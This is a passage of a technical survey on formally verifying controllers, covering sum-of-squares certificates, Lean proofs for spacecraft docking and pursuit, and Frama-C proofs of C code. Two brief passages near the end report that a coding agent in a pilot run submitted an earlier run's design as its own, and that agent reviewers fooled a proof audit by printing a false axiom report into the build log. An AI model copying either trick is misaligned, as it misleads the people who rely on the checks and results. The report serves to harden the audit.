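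*Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach to the Decision of Polynomial* (Monniaux, 2009) shows that such degenerate cases are common. Translating systems of polynomial inequalities into semidefinite problems generally produces problems that numerical methods have difficulty solving. This affects controllers less because their inequalities usually have slack.

Slack alone isn't enough, however, because some positive polynomials are not sums of squares. A variant of a polynomial that Motzkin published in 1967 shows this:

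$$p = x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 - 3x^2y^2 + 2.$$

The average of $x^4y^2$, $x^2y^4$ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, $x^2y^2$, so $p$ is never below 1. Suppose $p$ were a sum of squares of polynomials $h_i$. Since $p$ has no terms in $x^6$, $x^4$ or $x^2$, no $h_i$ can contain $x^3$, $x^2$ or $x$, and the same goes for $y$. That leaves only the monomials 1, $xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$. The only way to get $x^2y^2$ from a product of two of these is to square $xy$, so its coefficient in the sum can't be negative. But its coefficient in $p$ is −3, so $p$ is not a sum of squares.

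Bounds on the variables can avoid this problem. For example, if the claim only has to hold where $x^2 + y^2 \le 4$, the certificate can include a multiplier for that constraint. A theorem by Putinar then guarantees that a certificate exists for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the region. But the user has to choose the degree of the multipliers, and can't tell from a failed attempt whether the degree was too low or the inequality is false.

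## Exact rational identities: spacecraft controllers proved in Lean

ValidSDP keeps the solver's slightly wrong matrix and proves that a correct one lies nearby. The alternative is to find a correct matrix and write its entries as exact fractions. The inequality then follows from an algebraic identity, which any proof assistant can check by expanding brackets, without floating-point arithmetic or an analysis of rounding errors. However, the fractions can become very long.

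### From a rounded matrix to exact squares

The starting point is a polynomial $p$, a list of monomials $z$ and a solver's matrix $Q$ with $p \approx z^{\mathsf T}Qz$. The exact route has three steps:

1. Round every entry of $Q$ to a nearby fraction.
2. Restore the identity by adding the correction matrix $E$ from the ValidSDP section, so that $p = z^{\mathsf T}Qz$ exactly.
3. Factor the result as $Q = LDL^{\mathsf T}$, where $L$ has ones on its diagonal and zeros above it, and $D$ has entries only on its diagonal.

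The entries $d_1, d_2, \dots$ of $D$ are the pivots. The factorisation computes them column by column:

$$d_j = Q_{jj} - \sum_{k<j} L_{jk}^2 d_k,\qquad L_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_j}\Big(Q_{ij} - \sum_{k<j} L_{ik}L_{jk}d_k\Big)\quad (i>j).$$

The pivots $d_i$ are the numbers under the square roots in the Cholesky factorisation. Without the roots, the calculation uses only the four basic arithmetic operations, so rational inputs give rational results. If every pivot is positive, then $p = \sum_i d_i\,(L^{\mathsf T}z)_i^2$ is a sum of squares with positive weights.

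The quartic from the ValidSDP section shows all three steps. Two copies of the entry $t$ and the last diagonal entry must add up to −1. Suppose the solver returns −1.87 for $t$ and 2.75 for the diagonal entry, and gets everything else right. The sum is then −0.99. Subtracting 1/300 from each of the three entries gives $t = -\tfrac{281}{150}$ and $\tfrac{206}{75}$, which restores the identity. The pivots are

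$$2,\qquad \frac{146039}{45000} \approx 3.25,\qquad \frac{21646534}{10952925} \approx 1.98,$$

so this is a valid certificate.

The last pivot has an eight-digit numerator and denominator, although the solver's numbers had only two decimals. The $k$-th pivot is the determinant of the top left $k \times k$ block divided by the determinant of the previous block. The number of digits therefore grows roughly in proportion to $k$ if the program keeps every fraction in lowest terms, but it can grow exponentially if the program never cancels common factors. Even with cancelling, a matrix of 150 rows with five-digit entries can have a last pivot of about 700 digits. Simple fractions are therefore worth looking for. For example, $t = -2$ gives the pivots 2, 3 and 13/6.

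### When rounding fails

Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, rely on a theorem of Peyrl and Parrilo about when rounding works. If a polynomial has a Gram matrix strictly inside the set of positive semidefinite matrices, then rounding any sufficiently accurate approximation to that matrix and restoring the identity gives an exact certificate. If the matrix is on the boundary of that set, as with $Q(-3)$ earlier, a tiny rounding error can spoil the certificate.

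In *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates*, Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020) subtract a small multiple of every squared monomial from the polynomial, then use a solver to approximate the rest as a sum of squares. They use the subtracted squares to absorb the error. If these are too small, the program repeats the procedure with higher accuracy. This method also needs a polynomial with enough slack to allow the subtraction.

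Sometimes the boundary can be removed. Li, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *A Proof of the Dittert Conjecture in Dimension 4*, proved that a certain function of 4 × 4 nonnegative matrices whose entries add up to 4 is largest when every entry is 1/4. The inequality becomes an equality at that point, so every Gram matrix in their certificate lies on the boundary. Because the point is known exactly, they could replace the monomials with combinations that are zero there. This removed the direction that put the matrices on the boundary, and they rounded the smaller matrices that remained. Doing the same to $(x - \tfrac13)^2$, the example without slack from the start of the report, replaces the list $(1, x)$ with the single entry $x - \tfrac13$. The matrix is then the number 1, and a solver's 0.9998 rounds to it.

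### A controller with two variables

For a quadratic function of the state, step 2 isn't needed, because each coefficient determines its matrix entries. Take the system

$$x^+ = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 y,\qquad y^+ = \tfrac12 y,\qquad V(x,y) = x^2 + y^2,$$

where the plus sign marks the value one tick later. The claim is that $V$ at least halves at every tick. Expanding gives

$$\tfrac12 V(x,y) - V(x^+,y^+) = \tfrac14x^2 - \tfrac14xy + \tfrac3{16}y^2,\qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & -\tfrac18\\[2pt] -\tfrac18 & \tfrac3{16}\end{pmatrix}.$$

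The first pivot is 1/4 and the entry of $L$ below it is $-\tfrac18 \div \tfrac14 = -\tfrac12$. The second pivot is $\tfrac3{16} - \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$. So

$$\tfrac12 V(x,y) - V(x^+,y^+) = \tfrac14\left(x - \tfrac12y\right)^2 + \tfrac18y^2 \ge 0.$$

In Lean, with the mathematical library Mathlib, the proof takes a few lines:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem decrease (x y : ℝ) :
    (x/2 + y/4)^2 + (y/2)^2 ≤ 1/2 * (x^2 + y^2) := by
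  have h : 1/2 * (x^2 + y^2) - ((x/2 + y/4)^2 + (y/2)^2)
      = 1/4 * (x - y/2)^2 + 1/8 * y^2 := by ring
  have s : 0 ≤ 1/4 * (x - y/2)^2 + 1/8 * y^2 := by positivity
  linarith
```

The tactic `ring` proves the identity by expanding both sides. `positivity` proves that the right-hand side is at least zero, and `linarith` combines the two facts. If someone changed 1/8 to 1/9, `ring` would fail.

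A false claim leads to a negative pivot. For example, the claim that $V$ shrinks to at most 2/5 of its value gives the pivots 3/20 and −1/60. The claim fails for the state (5, 6), which moves to (4, 3), because $V$ drops from 61 to 25 and 2/5 of 61 is only 24.4. The smallest factor that works is $(9+\sqrt{17})/32 \approx 0.4101$, which is irrational, so a certificate in fractions must use a slightly larger one.

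The factor also determines how soon the state is guaranteed to be close to zero. If the squared distance halves at each tick, a state that starts at distance 1 is within 0.02 of zero after 12 ticks, since $2^{12} > 2500 = 1/0.02^2$. With the factor 0.411, the certified number falls to 9 ticks, while the true worst case is 8.

### Docking under a speed limit

Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, used this method for a spacecraft on the last metre or so of its approach to a target. The state $z = (x, y, v_x, v_y)$ gives the spacecraft's position and velocity relative to the target. The Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear model of relative motion in orbit, give the update $z^+ = Az + Bu$ for each second. The thrust is $u = Kz$, so the closed loop is $z^+ = A_{\text{cl}}z$ with $A_{\text{cl}} = A + BK$.

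A design consists of the gain matrix $K$ and a matrix $P$ that defines $V(z) = z^{\mathsf T}Pz$. All entries are fractions with denominators of at most 10,000. The decrease condition is

$$\rho P - A_{\text{cl}}^{\mathsf T}PA_{\text{cl}} \succ 0,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad V(z^+) \le \rho V(z)$$

for a fixed $\rho < 1$. The program tests it by checking that every pivot is positive, which takes milliseconds.

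The spacecraft must also slow down as it approaches. Its speed may be at most 0.2 m/s plus half its distance from the target, taken in metres. A sufficient condition for this is $h(z) \ge 0$, where

$$h(z) = 0.2^2 + 0.5^2(x^2+y^2) - v_x^2 - v_y^2 = \nu_0^2 + z^{\mathsf T}H_0z,\qquad \nu_0 = 0.2.$$

The proof has to show that $h \ge 0$ throughout the ellipsoid $V(z) \le c$. Control engineers use the S-procedure for this, a multiplier argument in which the multiplier is a single number $\lambda \ge 0$. It requires $H_0 + \lambda P \succeq 0$ and $\lambda c \le \nu_0^2$. The first condition gives $z^{\mathsf T}H_0z \ge -\lambda V(z)$, so within the ellipsoid

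$$h(z) \;\ge\; \nu_0^2 - \lambda V(z) \;\ge\; \nu_0^2 - \lambda c \;\ge\; 0.$$

The choice of $P$ matters a great deal here. In the two-variable system, treat $x$ as a position and $y$ as a speed, with $h = \tfrac1{25} + \tfrac14x^2 - y^2$. For $V = x^2 + y^2$, the first condition requires $\lambda \ge 1$, so $c$ is at most 1/25. The certified region is then a disc of radius 0.2, which excludes a spacecraft 1 metre away. The stretched function $V = \tfrac1{36}x^2 + y^2$ has the same limits on λ and $c$, but its region extends to $x = 1.2$. It also halves at every tick, because

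$$\tfrac12V(x,y) - V(x^+,y^+) = \tfrac1{144}\left(x-\tfrac12y\right)^2 + \tfrac{71}{288}y^2.$$

Induction extends these one-step facts to whole trajectories. A state in the ellipsoid stays there because $V$ never increases, so it satisfies the speed limit at every later tick. In Lean, this theorem is called `safe_forever`. For the docking time, let $c_0$ be the largest value of $V$ at the mission's three starting states, all of which must lie in the ellipsoid, and let α satisfy $\alpha\|z\|^2 \le V(z)$. Then

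$$\alpha\|z_n\|^2 \le V(z_n) \le \rho^nV(z_0) \le \rho^nc_0.$$

The certified docking time $N$ is the smallest $n$ for which $\rho^nc_0 \le \alpha \cdot 0.02^2$. From then on, the spacecraft is within 2 cm of the target and moving at no more than 2 cm/s. One typical design has $\rho = 0.7720$ and $N = 38$, and its Lean file contains 19 theorems.

### A target that tries to escape

In the second problem, the target has an engine of its own and can accelerate by up to 0.01 m/s² in any direction. Its thrust $w$ enters as a disturbance, $z^+ = A_{\text{cl}}z + Bw$. The certificate now has to show that

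$$\rho V(z) + \mu\|w\|^2 - V(A_{\text{cl}}z + Bw) \ge 0\quad\text{for all } z \text{ and } w.$$

The left-hand side is a quadratic function of six variables, four for the state and two for the thrust, so the same pivot test applies to a 6 × 6 matrix. With $\delta = \mu \cdot 0.01^2$, it follows that $V(z^+) \le \rho V(z) + \delta$. Repeating this step gives

$$V(z_n) \;\le\; \rho^nV(z_0) + \delta(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \cdots) \;=\; \rho^nV(z_0) + \frac{\delta}{1-\rho}.$$

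The first term on the right dies away, and the second gives the capture radius $\sqrt{\delta/((1-\rho)\alpha)}$.

Because the inequality holds for every allowed thrust at every tick, it covers every strategy the target might follow, including one based on perfect knowledge of the pursuer. Jain and colleagues explicitly state one case in Lean, where a function $g$ chooses an allowed thrust from the current state. The bound above holds for every such $g$, every starting state and every $n$. A simulation can only try particular strategies. In one test, 5,003 adversarial steps pushed the long-run distance to 0.0133, less than half the certified radius of 0.0286. For the same gains, a textbook choice of $P$ gives a larger certified radius of 0.0452.

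### Thrust limits, sensor errors and attitude

The docking model does not limit thrust. When a limit of 0.2 m/s² per axis is added, the command to each of the two thrusters can be below, within or above its range, and the Lean proof has a separate identity for each of the nine combinations. Of 12 docking designs, 11 kept a decrease certificate under this limit. A hand-made design took 942 lines of Lean and has a certified docking time of 641 steps.

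Jain and colleagues also treated sensor errors and the flight computer's rounding as bounded disturbances, like the evader's thrust. All 24 docking and pursuit designs stayed certified. The docking designs tolerate measurement errors of 2.5–4.8% of the docking tolerance, and 32-bit rounding had little effect, reducing the permitted error by at most 0.4%. The Lean proofs assume the bound on the rounding error, whereas Murray's Rocq proof derives one for neural networks.

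The third problem is turning a rigid body to a desired orientation. The state is a rotation matrix and a rate of rotation, 12 numbers in total, and the decrease condition has degree 4. The update formula maps a rotation matrix with rational entries to another such matrix, so the certificate can stay exact. A linear program finds an approximate sum of squares, using extra multipliers for the equations that a rotation matrix satisfies. The program then converts the result to rational numbers and restores the identity. Symmetry splits the 90 monomials into four blocks of 27, 21, 21 and 21.

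No continuous controller can bring every orientation to the target, so the theorem covers a limited region. It also covers only one step, and the Lean files contain no theorem about whole trajectories. For a hand-tuned controller, the certified region includes every orientation up to 126.9° from the target if the body is at rest.

### Who finds the certificates

All of these checks depend on someone supplying good values of $K$ and $P$. Jain and colleagues tested whether language models could do this better than classical methods. Each search kept a population of designs, and a checker scored new proposals by their certified docking time or capture radius. Language models wrote roughly one in eight proposals, and random mutation produced the rest. The table gives medians over 20 runs of up to 534 proposals each, and lower values are better.

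| Method | Docking time (steps) | Capture radius |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 152 | 0.0414 |
| CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser | 182 | 0.0445 |
| Standard classical design | 52 | 0.0339 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.0401 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.0299 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.0296 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.0286 |
| Classical optimiser that also tunes $P$ | 40 | 0.0286 |

Astra and Sol beat the standard designs on every run. But those designs choose $P$ by textbook rules, whereas the models choose it together with $K$. Jain and colleagues therefore added a classical optimiser that alternates between finding the best $P$ for a given $K$ and improving $K$ for that $P$, and it closed nearly all of the gap. On docking, the tests detected no difference between the optimiser and either model. On pursuit, the optimiser beat Sol but trailed Astra by 0.2%, and a finer search with a classical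 method then matched Astra's result. Astra also proposed the same pursuit design in the first batch of every run, and the experiments can't rule out that it recalled a known design. The results therefore don't show that language models have an advantage on these two problems.

Results on the attitude problem were mixed. CMA-ES and Astra both reached a median of 105.2°. When Opus wrote every proposal, its median was 115.7°, and its best run reached 128.2°, slightly more than the hand-tuned controller. Sol got worse when it wrote every proposal, falling from 98.5° to 93.7°.

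A separate experiment tested whether designs can be certified after the search instead of during it. The team ran random mutation on the docking problem and ranked designs only by their simulated cost. The search produced 10,120 new designs, none of which had a valid certificate. Of these, 9,399 passed a numerical stability test, so the team looked for new certificates for the controllers in those designs. Solving the Lyapunov equation with eight different weightings certified none of them, and semidefinite programming certified 2 after 3.7 hours of computing. When the team instead reserved half of the places in the search's pool of retained designs for certified ones, 515 of 10,120 new designs had certificates.

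The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe, since other certificates might exist. For example, a standard controller called LQR never exceeded the speed limit in simulation, but the team found no certificate for it. For some aggressive LQR controllers, as in the two-variable example, no ellipsoid the team tried contained the starting states while staying within the speed limit. A search that ignores this condition may move away from designs that meet it.

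### Axioms and exact arithmetic

The final designs come with 102 Lean files containing 1,535 theorems. Fixed templates turn each certificate into a Lean file, with the fractions written out in full, so the proof needs no language model or outside solver. An audit then lists the axioms behind every theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones. It rejects unfinished proofs, which Lean marks with a special axiom, and proofs that use compiled evaluation.

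The first version of this audit read the axiom report from the build log. In a review by language-model agents, one attack used a print command to write a false report into the log, and the audit accepted a proof of False. The current version calls Lean's own function for collecting axioms, and a regression test repeats the attack.

The same review showed why the step counts should be computed exactly. The docking time depends on a logarithm, and for ρ = 99996/100000 the floating-point calculation gave 10,000 steps instead of the correct 10,001, so a theorem claiming 10,000 would have been false. None of the published step counts changed when the team recomputed them exactly. The search on the attitude problem also used floating-point checks, and exact checking later accepted all 158 final designs. In these experiments, exact arithmetic mainly removed the need to argue that rounding was harmless.

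The audit and exact arithmetic cannot ensure a fair comparison between methods. In a pilot run, a coding agent found an earlier run's best design in the project's files and submitted it as its own. The certificate was valid, but the result was not evidence of the agent's ability to search. Jain and colleagues excluded the run and hid the files.

### A correct proof about a simplified spacecraft

The docking and pursuit theorems are about spacecraft motion approximated by the Euler method in one-second steps. In each step, the spacecraft moves at the velocity it had at the start of the second. A thrust therefore changes the velocity immediately but doesn't affect the position until the next step. In reality, a constant acceleration $u$ adds $\tfrac12u$ to the position during that first second.

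This matters for aggressive controllers. The best pursuit design has a position gain of about 0.75 and a velocity gain of about 1.75. Along one axis, ignoring the small orbital terms, the Euler model and the more accurate one are

$$\begin{pmatrix}x^+\\v^+\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\-0.75 & -0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}x^+\\v^+\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.625 & 0.125\\-0.75 & -0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\v\end{pmatrix}.$$

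The first matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 0.25, so errors eventually shrink to a quarter of their size at each step. The second has eigenvalues of about 0.55 and −0.68, so errors shrink much more slowly and change sign. The search had tuned the gains to a feature of the Euler model.

Jain and colleagues rechecked all 24 designs on the more accurate model, which assumes that each thruster holds its command for the full second. This model's matrices involve exponentials, so they bounded each entry between two fractions and tested the whole range exactly. Every design still had a certificate, and the docking times were 0.78 to 1.08 times their earlier values. But the pursuit ranking changed. The certified radius grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs that originally had the smallest radii, including those of Astra, Sol and Opus, and by a factor of 1.04 to 1.55 for the other six. Astra's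 radius rose from 0.0286 to at least 0.083, while the standard classical design's rose from 0.0339 to at most 0.053.

Each Lean file has a companion proof that the certified update is the Euler step for the stated gains and time step. This catches a mistyped coefficient, but it can't show that the Euler step is accurate enough. The recheck on the better model used exact fractions in Python, outside Lean, and covered only the ends of the one-second steps, so the speed limit remains unproved between those times.

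### Other exact proofs of stability and large inequalities

The Lyapunov proofs of Devadze and colleagues are an earlier example of the same approach, in a proof assistant called Minlog. One of their systems is

$$\dot x_1 = -x_1^3 + x_2,\qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 - x_2,$$

where the dot means the rate of change. With $V = 1.115(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, the cross terms cancel and $V$ falls at the rate $2.23(x_1^4 + x_2^2)$. Minlog's logic is constructive, so a proof that $V$ is positive away from zero must include a way to compute a positive lower bound. Minlog extracts this as a program. The formal proofs establish that $V$ is a Lyapunov function, and a textbook theorem supplies the step from there to stability. In the work on docking, by contrast, Lean also checks the induction over time.

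The largest example has three variables and ten squares. $V$ has three coefficients with four decimal places each, but one square has a weight of 375452958989124261245 divided by the square of an 11-digit number. The table compares certificate sizes.

| Inequality | Variables | Degree | Monomials in the longest list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking, decrease of $V$ | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pursuit, decrease of $V$ | 6 | 2 | 6 |
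| Attitude, decrease of $V$ | 12 | 4 | 90 |
| Minlog, largest example | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Dittert conjecture | 16 | 4 | 153 |

The Dittert certificate is by far the largest, with 2,328 squares: one sum of 152 and 136 smaller sums of 16 each. The smaller sums are multipliers for the conditions that the matrix entries, and the products of two entries, are nonnegative. Li and colleagues rounded the matrices for the smaller sums to multiples of 1/1331, then used a denominator of 32,767 for the large one. Lean confirms the identity by compiled evaluation, with `native_decide`, rather than entirely in its kernel, so this proof would fail the audit used for the spacecraft proofs.

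*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of systems with a larger trusted base. A language model proposes a Lyapunov function or a barrier function, which separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. SMT solvers or Lean then check the conditions on this function. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark systems, and their proofs involved 296 conditions. Lean proved 43 of these. For the other 253, the evidence is an SMT solver's report that no counterexample exists.

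Lean was most useful for functions such as the cosine. In one example, the safe region is the disc $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$, and the proof has to show that the motion points inwards everywhere on its edge. The barrier function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ changes there at the rate

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\frac{x_i^2}{1+x_i^2} \;-\; \tfrac15\left(7 - x_1^2\right)x_1x_2 \;+\; \tfrac25\,x_2^2\,(1+\cos x_1).$$

The only suitable SMT solver timed out after 30 seconds. A language model then wrote a Lean proof, which passed on the third attempt. On the circle, the first term is at least 1, the second is at least −7/10 and the last is never negative, so the rate is at least 3/10.

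SMT solvers proved all 41 polynomial systems among the 81, taking 1.65 seconds per system on average, while the language model with Lean alone proved 30, at an average of 512 seconds each. The model supplied only the function $V$ and had to find a proof that the inequalities hold, whereas the spacecraft certificates already contain the squares. Cao and colleagues also rechecked certificates from other tools under the exact conditions. Four of the seven from SynNLF, which uses numerical sum-of-squares checks, failed.

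In Zuo and colleagues' system, the language model proposes the squares themselves. A numerical method refines the proposal, rounding makes it exact, and Lean checks the identity. In a test on 522 polynomial inequalities, the system proved 44.1% of those with three variables and 11.7% of those with ten. The SMT solver Z3 solved 97.6% of the three-variable problems. On problems with eight variables, Z3 solved only 1.7%, while the system proved 21.7%.

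## Control code in C: Frama-C with the Alt-Ergo solver

The spacecraft theorems are about update matrices written in Lean, not the program that would run on board. Frama-C works on the C program itself, and the claim to be proved is written in comments beside the code.

### The three-state controller

The controller from the start of the report, which updates three numbers at every tick, takes about ten lines of C. The comments that begin with `@` are in ACSL (ANSI/ISO C Specification Language), Frama-C's annotation language. This is Roux's example with shorter variable names:

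```c
typedef struct { double x0, x1, x2; } state;

/*@ predicate inv(real a, real b, real c) =
      6.04*a*a - 9.65*a*b - 2.26*a*c
      + 11.36*b*b + 2.67*b*c + 3.76*c*c <= 1; */

/*@ requires \valid(s) && -1 <= u <= 1;
    requires inv(s->x0, s->x1, s->x2);
    ensures  inv(s->x0, s->x1, s->x2); */
void step(state *s, double u) {
  double a = s->x0, b = s->x1, c = s->x2;
  s->x0 =  0.9379*a - 0.0381*b - 0.0414*c + 0.0237*u;
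  s->x1 = -0.0404*a + 0.9680*b - 0.0179*c + 0.0143*u;
  s->x2 =  0.0142*a - 0.0197*b + 0.9823*c + 0.0077*u;
}
```

The predicate `inv` is the condition $V(x) \le 1$ with the numbers filled in. `requires` marks a precondition, `ensures` marks a postcondition, and `\valid(s)` means that `s` points to memory the function may use. The compiler ignores these comments.

### From the code to one inequality

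Frama-C's WP plugin works backwards from the postcondition. After the assignment `s->x0 = e`, a statement about `s->x0` is true exactly when the same statement with `e` in place of `s->x0` was true before. Three such substitutions turn the postcondition into a condition on the old state and the input. The precondition must imply this condition, which is the one-tick claim from the start of the report. With rounded coefficients, the polynomial that must stay at or below 1 is

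$$\begin{aligned}
V(x') \approx{}& 5.666x_0^2 - 10.016x_0x_1 - 2.389x_0x_2 + 10.958x_1^2 + 2.482x_1x_2 + 3.680x_2^2\\
&+ u\,(0.119x_0 + 0.107x_1 + 0.034x_2) + 0.003u^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The raw formula is more complicated because the state is stored in memory. Each $x_i$ appears as the value at some address, and the prover must also show that writing to one field does not change the others. The Why3 platform then translates the formula into the input languages of different provers.

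Z3 solves similar problems with two state variables in seconds, but it ran for a few days on this one without returning an answer. Removing the pointers and leaving only the arithmetic didn't help. A modified version of the SMT solver Alt-Ergo proved the formula in a fraction of a second.

### Searching for multipliers

Roux, Iguernlala and Conchon (2018), in *A Non-linear Arithmetic Procedure for Control-Command Software Verification*, describe the modification, which connects Alt-Ergo to a semidefinite solver. For the controller, Alt-Ergo has to refute three assumptions, the last of which comes from negating the claim:

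$$p_1 = 1 - V(x) \ge 0,\qquad p_2 = 1 - u^2 \ge 0,\qquad p_3 = V(x') - 1 \ge 0.$$

The second one comes from Alt-Ergo's interval component, which keeps a lower bound $a$ and an upper bound $b$ for each polynomial $p$. The extension combines the two bounds into the inequality $(p - a)(b - p) \ge 0$.

It then searches for polynomials $r_i$ that are never negative and satisfy

$$-\sum_i r_i\,p_i > 0 \quad\text{everywhere}.$$

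As with a Farkas vector, this rules out any point that satisfies all the assumptions, because every product $r_ip_i$ would be at least zero there.

The multipliers 0.98499, 0.015 and 1 work for the controller. They give

$$-\sum_i r_i\,p_i = 0.98499\,V(x) + 0.015\,u^2 - V(x') + 0.00001.$$

The first three terms on the right form a quadratic function of $x$ and $u$ that is never negative, so the total is at least 0.00001. Therefore $V(x') \le 0.99999$ after every tick, and the inequality has a slack of only about one part in 100,000.

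Here the multipliers are plain numbers, as in the S-procedure for the spacecraft. In general, the extension allows each $r_i$ to have degree about $d - \deg p_i$, where $d$ is the highest degree among the $p_i$. This keeps the search small, but the extension can miss proofs that need multipliers of higher degree.

The extension checks the semidefinite solver's answer with the padded Cholesky test from the ValidSDP section, once for each $r_i$ and once for the combination. The combination must be strictly positive, so the extension requires its list of monomials to include the constant 1. The monomials are then never all zero, so a positive definite matrix gives a positive value at every point.

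If this check fails, the extension tries again with exact fractions. The second attempt can use equations and strict inequalities, so it can prove some claims that have no slack. One example has four variables with $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ and

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = x_3^2 + x_4^2 + 2,\qquad x_1x_3 + x_2x_4 = 0,\qquad p = x_3x_4 - x_1x_2 > 0.$$

These conditions have no solution, but $(0, \sqrt2, 0, 0)$ satisfies all of them except that $p$ is 0 there instead of positive. Rounding the solver's output gives an identity which, whenever the two equations hold, reduces to

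$$\tfrac12(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\,p + \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2)\,x_1x_2 + p = 0.$$

The first two terms are never negative and the third is positive, which is a contradiction. However, the search now includes products of the constraints, and the number of products grows exponentially with the number of constraints. Three inequalities need eight multipliers.

### The 2018 benchmark and today's solvers

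Roux and colleagues compared their extension of Alt-Ergo 1.30 with solvers from the latest SMT-COMP, a yearly solver competition, and with dReal, which splits the space into boxes and uses interval arithmetic. Each run had a limit of 900 seconds and 2 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each solver proved.

| Problems | Total | Alt-Ergo 1.30 | With extension | CVC4 | SMT-RAT | Yices2 | Z3 | dReal |
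|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers in C | 67 | 11 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, arithmetic only | 67 | 13 | 67 | 14 | 18 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| Flyspeck | 20 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 16 |
| Global optimisation | 14 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 9 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because Alt-Ergo's designers built it with C's memory model in mind. The extension handled controllers with up to a dozen variables, while the other solvers handled at most two. dReal scales poorly because it has to prove that one ellipsoid lies inside another that is barely larger, and the number of boxes needed to fill the gap between them grows exponentially with the number of variables.

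Almost all of the gain came from the approximate check, which proved 163 of the 168 problems by itself. The exact one proved 36.

On the competition's own problems, the extension did much worse than the best solvers. In real arithmetic, it proved 4,029 of 6,549 problems, while Z3 proved 5,355. In integer arithmetic, it proved 502 of 1,146, while Yices2 proved 924. At least one other solver proved every problem that the extension did. The approximate check failed on these problems mostly because the inequalities had no slack.

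These counts are eight years old, and Roux claims superiority only over the solvers of that time. In the 2026 test by Zuo and colleagues, Z3 did well with three variables but not with eight. The controller formula has four, including the input, so a current version of Z3 might be able to prove it.

The extension is a separate version of Alt-Ergo, so the main release may not be able to prove the controller formula. The latest main release is 2.6.3, from April 2026, according to *An SMT Solver for Software Verification*, a page by OCamlPro, the company that develops Alt-Ergo. OCamlPro (2024) describes the main changes in version 2.6 as better reasoning about bit-vectors and algebraic data types and a rewritten interval component. The main release has a built-in simplex plugin for inequalities, and OCamlPro's *Plugins* explains how outside developers can register their own. OSDP, the library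 that connects Alt-Ergo to semidefinite solvers, is still available, and *package osdp* (2024) lists version 1.1.1.

### Writing the proof into the code

The alternative is to put the proof steps in the annotations, so that the prover has less to find. In *Optimization of Lyapunov Invariants in Verification of Software Systems*, Roozbehani, Megretski and Feron (2011) proposed treating a program as a dynamical system and using convex optimisation to find invariants that rule out overflow or guarantee termination. In *From Design to Implementation*, Wang, Jobredeaux and colleagues (2013) built a toolchain that generates a controller's C code and its invariants together.

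The engineer draws the controller in Simulink, a graphical design tool, and adds a block containing the matrix of the ellipsoid. An extended version of the code generator Gene-Auto then writes the C program. It puts the ellipsoid in the function's precondition and postcondition, and also works out an ellipsoid for the variables after each assignment. It uses two rules:

- **Affine rule.** When a line assigns a linear expression to a variable, the tool computes the image of the current ellipsoid under that assignment. If the line merely copies a variable, the new ellipsoid is flat, because the two values are always equal. The tool therefore stores the inverse of the usual matrix, which can also describe flat ellipsoids.
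- **S-procedure rule.** If $x^{\mathsf T}P_1x \le 1$ for the state and $y^{\mathsf T}P_2y \le 1$ for the input, then $\mu\,x^{\mathsf T}P_1x + (1-\mu)\,y^{\mathsf T}P_2y \le 1$ for any μ between 0 and 1. This puts both in one ellipsoid. The worked example has μ = 0.9991, which plays the same role as the multipliers 0.98499 and 0.015 above.

After the last assignment, the tool has an ellipsoid that contains the new state, and this must fit inside the original one.

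Qed, a simple prover inside WP, handles the trivial formulas. Why3 passes the others to the proof assistant PVS, where Wang and colleagues wrote one automatic proof strategy for each rule. They also had to prove in PVS all the axioms about vectors and matrices in their ACSL library. PVS's matrix library could not handle the final containment test, so a separate numerical program does it, which leaves this crucial step without a PVS proof.

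The toolchain detected an error that Wang and colleagues planted by flipping the sign of one gain in a two-state example. The final ellipsoid then let the first state variable reach about 57.9, compared with 38.5 in the original, and the containment test failed. Wang and colleagues also applied the toolchain to a laboratory helicopter and to an industrial controller for an unmanned F/A-18.

### The physical system as ghost code

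Whether the vehicle stays on course depends on its equations as well as its controller, so a bound on the controller's memory isn't enough to prove it. Those equations are not in the controller's code, and adding them would mean verifying a different program from the one that runs in flight.

Khalife, Garoche and Farhood (2025), in *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code*, avoid this with ghost code, which consists of statements inside ACSL comments that Frama-C reads and the compiler ignores. The ghost code holds the state of the plant, as control engineers call the physical system. The controller's contract then covers one tick of the whole loop:

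1. Before the call, the combined state of plant and controller lies in an ellipsoid, the disturbances are within their limits, and the sensor reading matches the plant's state.
2. The real controller code computes the command $u$ and updates its own memory.
3. A ghost function computes the plant's next state from $u$.
4. The combined state must lie in the ellipsoid again.

No model of a plant is exact. In one of the examples, a spring connects two rotating bodies, and its stiffness is $0.075 + 0.025\delta$, where δ can take any value between −1 and 1 and can change at every tick. Let φ be the quantity that δ multiplies, and let $\vartheta = \delta\varphi$. The proof treats ϑ as a free input that only has to satisfy

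$$\varphi^2 - \vartheta^2 \ge 0.$$

Every allowed δ satisfies this, so a proof for all such ϑ covers the real spring. When φ and ϑ are vectors and $|\delta| \le \alpha$, the condition becomes

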